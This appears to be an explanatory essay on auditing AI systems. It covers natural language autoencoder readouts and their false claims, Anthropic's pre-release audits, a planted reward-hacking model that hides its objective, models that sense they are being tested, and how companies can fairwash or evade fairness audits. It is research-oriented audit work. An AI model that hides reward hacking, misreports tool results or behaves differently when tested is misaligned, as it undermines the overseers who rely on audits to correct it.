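The training loss does not compare the readout with the facts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth.

The proof works by relabelling. Suppose an autoencoder correctly writes "women's college" when it reads the activations of the invented recruitment model. Now change the verbalizer so that it writes "private education" wherever it would have written "women's college", and the other way round. Change the reconstructor so that it swaps the phrases back before rebuilding the activation. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, then

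(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The two swaps cancel out, so the rebuilt activations and the score do not change, but a reviewer who takes the readout literally now believes something false.

This shows that a misleading autoencoder with a high score can exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The head start makes that less likely, as does a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial way of writing. In early runs without the head start, some readouts turned into garbled text while the share of variance explained went up. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner deliberately started an autoencoder with implausible readouts. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard one, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The judge found only 7.6% of the standard one's claims plausible.

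*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a readout may contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it incorrectly. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the readout incorrectly claimed that the text referred to a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The name would still help a reconstructor recover the activation, because it points to the right country and subject.

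### How often are readouts false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split readouts into separate claims and compare each with the text the model had been processing. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training. However, on five tests with known answers, another model could infer more from the readouts as training went on, although on one test accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%.

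Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the readouts for neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared only once. Anthropic's researchers therefore read for themes and repetition. This is sensible, but a reviewer's verdict may depend on a detail. "Education" would be a correct theme for the recruitment model, but the reviewer would not learn from it that the model marks down women's colleges.

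The reconstructor can also be used to check claims. If a claim reflects the activation, deleting it from the readout should increase the reconstruction error. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true. Deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the related ones serve as useful hints.

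The researchers also checked whether the wording of the readouts carried information that a human reader can't see. They paraphrased the readouts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The share of variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the text. These tests don't show that the readouts are true, because a false statement stays false when it is paraphrased.

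Later research found a worse pattern in open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three of them and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each one, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the readout contained three wrong names.

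The 75% includes claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, so the rate of outright falsehood is lower. Some of these claims may describe what the model expected to come next. This difference in counting, along with the different models and judges, may explain why Anthropic found a flat rate and Lek and colleagues a rising one. The same readouts were also informative enough that a judge who saw only the readout could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options in at least 96% of cases.

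Lek and colleagues attribute this combination to training, which rewards a claim if it helps rebuild the activation, whether or not the text supports it. Training also gives no reward for some accurate information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The statement "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The statement therefore earns no reward, because it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess.

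The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, and "left or right" does help with that task. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The readouts remained about as informative overall. Despite the improvement, a reviewer would still find no support in the text for most of what she read.

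Other causes may lie in the verbalizer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, suggest that it may be poorly matched to the activations, or may fill gaps with whatever its training as a language model makes likely. For example, given a text about an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner, it might produce a fluent sentence that names the wrong host. Their method first reconstructs the original text from the activation, with rewards for correct names and numbers, and then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised scores for the gist of a text by up to 0.17 and for details by up to 0.09. On clinical summaries, it also invented patients' names far less often. But a reviewer usually has the text already and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

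These checks compare readouts with the input, which anyone can read. They do not cover claims about what the model believes or intends, because there is no such text to compare those claims with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their findings on false claims do not extend to claims about the model's thinking.

### Tracing a wrong tool result

Independent evidence can sometimes confirm a claim about the model's thinking. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the tool, which was deliberately faulty, returned 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

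The readouts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had then relied on its own answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

The researchers then checked this explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, these features contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

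The graph is good evidence for where 491 came from, but it doesn't establish what the references to deception meant, and a reviewer's verdict might depend on that. A reviewer who read only the word "deception" might decide that the model had lied on purpose, while one who read only the arithmetic might see a harmless shortcut.

Another case had firmer confirmation. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readouts showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed it by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

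Researchers can also edit a readout and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the couplet about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the readout, and replaced related words too. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers shifted the model's own activation in the direction from the original version to the edited one. The model then used "mouse" and "house" as the rhyme instead of "rabbit". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

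### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic's most important use of readouts is to check whether a model believes it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. Safety tests are less informative if the model realises it is in one and behaves better than usual, and it may realise this without writing it down. In a simulated scenario that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model declined and mentioned no suspicion in its written reasoning, but one readout contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

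To measure this, the researchers took readouts at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any readout referred to a test. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of tests for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The method also flagged two of 50 separate coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, both about designing tests. The false-alarm rate therefore seems low.

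Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from three checks that readouts can detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use. They tended to become less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic, and they rose or fell when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test.

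The results of the first two checks could also arise because test questions look different from ordinary requests. A verbalizer might respond to that difference even if the model had drawn no conclusion from it. The third check shows that the readouts follow the activations, but it is partly circular because the researchers added the idea of a test to the same activations that the verbalizer read. The evidence makes it likely that the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so, but the percentages don't show how often. The researchers advise using the percentages only for comparisons.

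In the blackmail test, the readouts also revealed the model's suspicion less often than the model wrote it down. This was partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a long response, but even the readouts for tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. A reviewer therefore can't treat the absence of suspicion in a readout as evidence that the model had none.

### The deliberately misaligned model

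A model with a planted objective allows a stricter test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reward-hacking model from the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. The model had learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that the systems used to score AI models share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to act on many of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in the scoring.

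Without access to the training data, agents with readouts won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and found readouts that mentioned "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases, so it revealed the odd behaviour but not its cause.

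This is a clear advantage over labels, though the agents with readouts still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack, because earlier research had shown which layer of this model contained the relevant information. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its readouts mentioned individual preferences but never the scoring flaws that connected them. The agents never audited an innocent model, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate.

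It is also unclear where the readouts got their information. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. It may have read the secret from the activations, or it may have recalled the secret when an activation contained something related. An auditor who confirms the clue by other means can use it either way, but if the verbalizer was recalling the secret, the result is weaker evidence that readouts reflect what is in an activation.

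### Secret words

Tests with secret words avoid this problem. Researchers train a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. They then apply a verbalizer that wasn't trained on the secret. If the word appears in a readout, it can't have come from the text or from such training.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with twelve such models and found the secret word in the readouts for 14% to 27% of tokens. The verbalizers had learned to read only the original models. This matters because an auditor is likely to receive a modified copy and can't afford to train a new verbalizer for each one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the modified model's and had a verbalizer describe the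 difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the test models.

These results are the best evidence that readouts can uncover something a model conceals. But a secret word is relatively easy to detect, because the model has to represent the word internally to give hints about it, and the researchers knew which word to search for. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice that "moon" kept coming up among many other claims, most of them perhaps wrong.

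### How sure is the tool?

A reviewer could cope with many wrong readouts if the tool showed which ones to doubt. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether activation oracles, which were among the better tools in AuditBench, can do this. These oracles are trained to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples with known answers.

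The researchers asked four oracles to name a secret word, 6,000 times each, and compared several ways of measuring the oracles' confidence. One was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appeared. A third was to give the oracle 20 candidate words and calculate how likely it was to produce each one.

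The table gives the share of correct answers, then a score for each measure of confidence. The score is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Oracle for | Correct, free answer | Correct, from list | Stated number | Repeated answers | List of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
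| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Asking an oracle how confident it is won't help a reviewer judge whether its answer is right. One oracle gave its confidence as "100" practically every time, and another's stated confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong.

The other two measures worked well. When the oracle chose from a list of candidates, the most confident half of its answers were correct at least nine times out of ten. But this requires the reviewer to know the possible answers in advance. If her list for the recruitment model included "private education" but not "women's college", the oracle would have to choose among wrong answers. Repeating the question needs no list, so it is more useful when searching for unknown behaviour. It can expose an oracle that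 is guessing, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### What the transcript already reveals

Many tests of readouts cover facts that anyone could find in the conversation. Denamganaï points out that a readout can't add information about such facts. The activation gets them only from the text, and the readout gets them only from the activation. Each step can lose information but not create it. A tool may therefore do well on these tests without giving a reviewer anything she couldn't have read in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests.

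Denamganaï measured how much is lost along the way. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true descriptions and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. One false version, for example, turned a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A second language model then tried to pick the true description, using either the transcript or a readout of one activation near the end. Its score s was the share of false versions that it ranked below the true one. Some descriptions give themselves away, so Denamganaï also measured a baseline b, the score with a readout from the wrong conversation, and reported

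gain = (s − b) ÷ (1 − b).

With readouts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, s was 0.615 and b was 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain was about 25% with readouts from Gemma-3-12B and between 92% and 100% with the transcript. The readouts were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the false options described other conversations, the judge ranked the true description above them about 86% of the time with Qwen's readouts.

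The comparison is somewhat unfair to readouts. Each came from a single token, whereas Anthropic advises looking for claims that recur across several. The design also favored the transcript, because Denamganaï had kept only false versions that a judge could reject by reading the transcript. Even so, a reviewer needs to tell a true description from a similar false one, and the readouts helped little with that.

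Readouts would be most valuable for questions about a model that its transcript can't answer, and Denamganaï tested one such case. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. The hint changed the model's answer in some cases and matched the answer it would have given anyway in others. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so only a second run without the hint shows whether it changed the answer.

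A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell the two cases apart to some extent, so the activations contained some information about the difference. But the readouts never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them recovered little of that information. An activation oracle did no better, although Denamganaï only asked it to describe the text in general and never asked about the hint. A reviewer of the recruitment model faces the same kind of question when she sees that the model rejected an applicant who attended a women's college and wants to know whether the college caused the rejection.

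### Readouts in use

Developers increasingly need such tools because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from fully explaining neural networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

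Lindsey argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor activations directly. Natural language autoencoders are one such technique, and Anthropic has used them to audit models before release. They require a lot of computation because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Even in an audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to read out every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

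## Can statistical tests and wider access catch what reading misses?

The company whose model is under review usually writes the explanation and often picks the data the auditor sees. If an auditor can't tell a misleading explanation from an honest one by reading it, they can use statistical tests to look for signs of deception or ask for information the company doesn't control.

Most of the methods below apply to models that make yes-or-no decisions about people from ordinary inputs such as age or income. The studies test whether calculation can expose a misleading surrogate or a manipulated audit. None of them involves human readers or checks the labels on a model's internals.

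### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that explanations produced after a decision can't settle a dispute between parties with opposed interests. A company that builds a skin-cancer tool wants the doctors who use it to understand it, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has no reason to want the applicant to understand the decision, because the applicant may use the explanation to prove discrimination.

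The bank can choose among many plausible explanations, so it doesn't have to lie. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four standard methods gave markedly different explanations of one model's prediction. Another common kind of explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, such as an income €10,000 higher. The researchers found more than 100 of these for each person in a German credit dataset. The bank can also choose among equally accurate models. Two diabetes models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even for a patient with matching predictions. Bordt and colleagues conclude that no single explanation is the correct one, so an examiner has no standard by which to reject the bank's choice.

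They add that an examiner who can check an explanation doesn't need it. To find out whether the explanation has anything to do with the model, she must be able to submit cases to the model. Once she can, they advise her to ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates on data she has chosen.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a technical reply that takes away much of the company's choice. Their system works in three steps:

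1. Before it receives any cases, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model. The settings of the explanation method are also fixed in advance.
2. A customer submits a case together with a random number. The explanation method, LIME, tries out many variations of the case and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. The customer's number helps determine the variations, so the company can't pick convenient ones.
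3. The company returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the company calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model, but reveals nothing else about the model.

For neural networks and the standard version of LIME, the company needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed 0.12 seconds to check it. An applicant could then be sure that the explanation came from the model that refused her, but not that it mentioned the decisive reason, because a correctly calculated explanation can leave that out. The system prevents tampering, but it doesn't resolve the objection that several explanations are equally defensible.

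A better reply to the claim that explanations are redundant is that they can suggest what to test. Direct testing works well when the examiner already knows what to test, such as whether a model treats men and women differently. In AuditBench, the agent had no such starting point, but accurate labels gave it one for the model biased against AI regulation. This use of explanations is compatible with Bordt and colleagues' argument, because they object to explanations that the company provides and accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods. An auditor can use explanations this way if she produces them herself or treats the company's only as leads.

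### Can customers check each other's explanations?

Customers could pool the explanations they receive and look for contradictions. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it rejects people like her because of their low income. If similar applicants with low incomes got loans, the explanation would be wrong.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data this check requires. They treat each explanation as a simple rule plus a region of similar cases in which the rule should match the model. The pool can test the rule only if it contains other people from the same region. If a region covers one person in 100,000, a pool of 10,000 customers will usually contain nobody else from it. With many inputs, the regions are often far smaller, and the check requires an impractical number of cases.

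They conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations in typical modern applications, even with a campaigning organisation's help, and that a third party with more access to the model would have to do it. The result assumes that the pool is a random sample. An auditor who can choose which cases to submit could concentrate on one region. Even a successful check would only show that the rules match the decisions nearby, and the rules in a misleading explanation can match them too.

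### Lopsided errors

A surrogate that covers all of a model's decisions is easier to check. To make an unfair model look fair, it has to disagree with the model about some people, and those disagreements tend to favour one group. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned this into a test called FRAUD-Detect. They imagine customers who suspect discrimination and give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor demands a surrogate from the company and then proceeds as follows:

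1. She runs the surrogate on every customer in the pool.
2. Within each group, she takes the people whom the model approved and calculates what shares of them the surrogate approves and rejects. She does the same for the people whom the model rejected.
3. She measures how much these four rates differ between the groups.
4. She flags the surrogate if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The invented lender from the earlier example approved 480 of 800 applicants in group A and 60 of 200 in group B. The table compares two surrogates for the lender's model.

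| Decisions | Honest: group A | Honest: group B | Fairwashed: group A | Fairwashed: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 432 | 54 | 438 | 57 |
| Only the model approves | 48 | 6 | 42 | 3 |
| Only the surrogate approves | 32 | 14 | 2 | 53 |
| Both reject | 288 | 126 | 318 | 87 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

Each surrogate disagrees with the model in 100 of 1,000 cases, so both have a fidelity of 90%. The honest surrogate disagrees with the model in 10% of cases in every combination of group and decision. Most of the fairwashed surrogate's disagreements are rejections of people in group A whom the model approved or approvals of people in group B whom the model rejected. As a result, it approves 55% of each group, although the model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

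Comparing fidelity group by group would expose this surrogate, with 94.5% for group A and 72% for group B. It would miss one that made equally many errors in both groups but in opposite directions, which is why FRAUD-Detect keeps the two kinds of error apart. Its statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ:

C = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ qₖ).

Here the p values are the four rates for group A, the q values are those for group B, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the honest surrogate, the rates are the same in both groups, so C = 0. For the fairwashed surrogate, C is about 0.45. Almost all of this comes from the applicants the model rejected, because the surrogate approves 38% of them in group B but fewer than 1% in group A.

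It might seem simpler to check whether the surrogate looks fairer than the model. But the honest surrogate does too, since it approves 58% of group A and 34% of group B. When the error rates are the same in both groups,

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F),

where T is the share of approved people whom the surrogate also approves, and F is the share of rejected people whom it approves. Here the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.30 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this shrinkage is unavoidable for an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates. A smaller gap is therefore no proof of bad intent.

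### How well does FRAUD-Detect work?

The researchers tried the test on the US census, Portuguese bank and Florida reoffending data used in earlier fairwashing research. The test statistic generally rose as the surrogates became more deceptive. When decision trees explained a random forest on the Florida data, halving the apparent unfairness quadrupled the statistic.

But the right threshold varies widely. For decision trees that explained a neural network on the bank data, the statistic averaged 0.045 with slight fairwashing and 0.046 with strong fairwashing. On the Florida data, it averaged 0.136 even with slight fairwashing. An auditor who used one threshold for both datasets would either miss nearly all the fairwashing in the bank data or flag nearly every explanation in the Florida data. These averages also don't show what hit rate or false-alarm rate to expect.

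The test is weaker if the company knows about it. One black box on the Florida data had an approval gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate that showed no gap could pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 0.107. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust based on such results, but even with the stricter threshold, a company could hide half of the gap. That threshold would also cause many false alarms, because surrogates of the same type with only slight fairwashing averaged 0.10.

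To use FRAUD-Detect, the auditor needs the real decisions, each person's group and the ability to run the surrogate. She can already calculate the model's real approval gap from the decisions and groups, so the test adds only evidence that the company misrepresented the gap, which may matter in court.

It can't detect a surrogate that matches the model's decisions but gives the wrong reasons for them. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example with two identical inputs, the explanation matched every decision, so it made no errors in either group and C would be zero.

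### A second source of data

FRAUD-Detect assumes that the decisions in the pool are real. But in an official audit, the company may answer the auditor's queries through a special interface that gives fairer answers than its customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that an auditor with no other source can't detect this, because answers that meet the fairness standard look just like answers from a fair model, however many the auditor collects.

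Their solution is to compare the official answers with a source that the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as the website its customers use. For the invented recruitment model, the auditor could submit CVs through the ordinary application page and see whether the results match. But the two sources may not record the same facts. If the official interface requires an applicant's gender and the website only takes a CV, the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. For French names, a simple rule based on the last letter was right 94.2% of the time.

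Wrong guesses produce mismatches even when the company is honest. With this rule, she should expect about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. She therefore sets a limit that an honest company would go over at most 5% of the time, and suspects manipulation only if the number of mismatches exceeds that limit.

The researchers simulated such an audit with census data and a model that gave women the favourable prediction at 24% of the rate for men. The company changed just enough answers to appear to meet the 80% standard. The auditor detected this 70% of the time when she used 127 of her 750 queries for cross-checking, and almost always when she used about 340. The more queries she uses for cross-checking, the less precisely she can measure unfairness.

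The guarantee is a minimum number of comparisons for any chosen level of confidence. It holds only if the company can't recognise the auditor on its website and she knows from independent evidence how often her guesses are right. If the company supplied that figure, it could make its manipulation look like ordinary error.

### What the auditor already knows

Sometimes an auditor has no second source but knows the correct answers to some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies whether those answers are enough to detect a dishonest company. A company that changes its answers to close a gap between groups will usually make more errors. The auditor therefore sets a maximum error rate, based on how well good models do on the task, and treats a company that exceeds it as dishonest.

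The auditor has to keep her cases secret. The researchers prove that a company that knows what she will accept can always find answers that look both fair and accurate, as long as such answers exist. They consider FRAUD-Detect vulnerable to this because its auditor uses the company's own model as her reference.

With a secret dataset, she can calculate her chance of detecting manipulation in advance, assuming that all models compatible with her data are equally likely. The chance depends on the distance from her correct answers to the nearest set of fair answers, and on how much error she tolerates. If the correct answers show no gap between groups, the distance is zero and so is her chance, because fair answers then look normal. Her chance reaches 100% when the distance equals the tolerated error.

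In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US employment records, companies could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that could stay hidden shrank to zero in only one of the four settings, a model that recognised smiles. Good models make few errors on that task, so the auditor can set a strict limit. Lending and hiring are probably more like predicting employment, where even good models are often wrong and the limit has to be looser. The analysis also assumes that an honest company never exceeds the limit, so it doesn't measure how often false alarms would occur in practice.

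### Does the sample match the full data?

In other audits, the company selects a sample of its records and the auditor measures fairness on that sample. A skewed selection can make the result false even if every record is real. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset could detect the skew.

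Their main type of test draws many random samples from the full data, each the same size as the company's sample, and measures how much each differs from the full data. The authority becomes suspicious if the company's sample differs more than 95% of the random samples do. The researchers combined seven tests that compare different features of the data in different ways, and treated a sample as manipulated if it failed any of them.

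The table gives the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's. A value of 0.8 passes the usual legal test. The last two columns show the highest value the researchers found in any sample that passed all seven statistical tests.

| Dataset | Full data | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
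| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests kept every sample well below 0.8 on the first four datasets but failed on the other three. For income and travel time, the real values were already close to the legal standard, so a small change was enough to meet it. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so a few records can change the ratio greatly.

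Larger samples helped on every dataset, and Lafargue and colleagues recommend them along with a combination of tests. Combining tests also increases false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest samples, seven together wrongly flag between 5% and 35%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

An authority that holds the full data can also calculate the ratio from it. The tests are most useful for deciding whether the company misled the auditor, or whether an auditor who has seen only a sample can rely on it.

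### Changes after the audit

A company can answer every question truthfully and then deploy a different model. Verma and colleagues calculated how much unfairness such a company can add if its new model has to agree with the old one only on the cases the auditor checked. The increase in the approval gap is at least

(N − B) ÷ s,

or zero if this is negative. B is the number of cases checked, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other group.

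Suppose each group has 500 members, and the model approves 60% of one and 30% of the other. The company could reverse 200 rejections in the favoured group and 150 approvals in the other, so N = 350. If the auditor checks 100 of these cases, the gap in approval rates can still grow by (350 − 100) ÷ 500 = 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. She would have to check all 350 to rule out any increase.

This remains possible even with the best choice of cases, and a random selection would usually protect the reviewer less. If her cases must also represent the model as a whole, she can't concentrate on the 350 that matter, which may let the company mislead her more.

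The calculation assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions. In experiments with ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap grew less than the formula predicts, but larger audits still didn't eliminate the problem. A cryptographic commitment like ExpProof's would address the problem more directly, because customers could check that the company was still using the audited model. Repeated audits would also help, since the company would have to keep its behaviour consistent.

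### Is asking the model questions enough?

All these tests treat the model as a black box, which means the auditor can query it but not inspect its internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access than this, and they distinguish four levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can see | What she can do with it |
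|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her own inputs | Run test sets and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Use it to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | Parameters, activations and gradients | Search for failures more efficiently, use interpretability tools, train the model further to reveal hidden abilities |
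| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results | Trace problems to their source and design better tests |

They mainly argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor finds only the kinds of failure she thinks of. She can easily miss rare failures, such as those caused by trojans. She also can't tell whether a safe answer comes from the model or from a filter placed around it. And a company that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying reasoning.

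Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum an audit should have, arguing that it works for every kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and provides concrete evidence about the system itself. They also say that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor is testing the system that customers use, which the two-source audit has to check. The two papers are closer on the need for stronger access than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also ask when an audit requires it.

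White-box access would help most with false concept labels, because an auditor would depend much less on the company's wording. By running the recruitment model on new applications and reading its activations, she could check whether the feature labeled "private education" responds to private colleges that admit men. She could also switch the feature off, or train her own sparse autoencoder and write her own labels.

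Companies object that wider access could expose their models to theft. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a company's computers without letting them copy the parameters. It is unclear whether auditors would use this access well, because interpretability tools have had mixed results in auditing games.

### What does EU law require?

European law gives people affected by a decision a right to information, and gives authorities the means to check that information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious consequences can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an Austrian credit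 assessment, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

The court added that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 explanations of this type per person, so a company could comply and still choose a convenient one. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides what the person may see.

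The draft AI Act that Bordt and colleagues examined contained no general duty to explain decisions. The final Act, adopted in 2024, includes a limited one in Article 86, which covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. A person significantly affected by a decision made using such a system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't prescribe a method for producing this explanation.

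Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where they need it for their work. Lafargue and colleagues' tests require this kind of access. An authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

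Most of the requirements the authorities would check don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 74 won't give an applicant who doubts her explanation the right to inspect the model or its data herself, and she will have to persuade an authority to do it.
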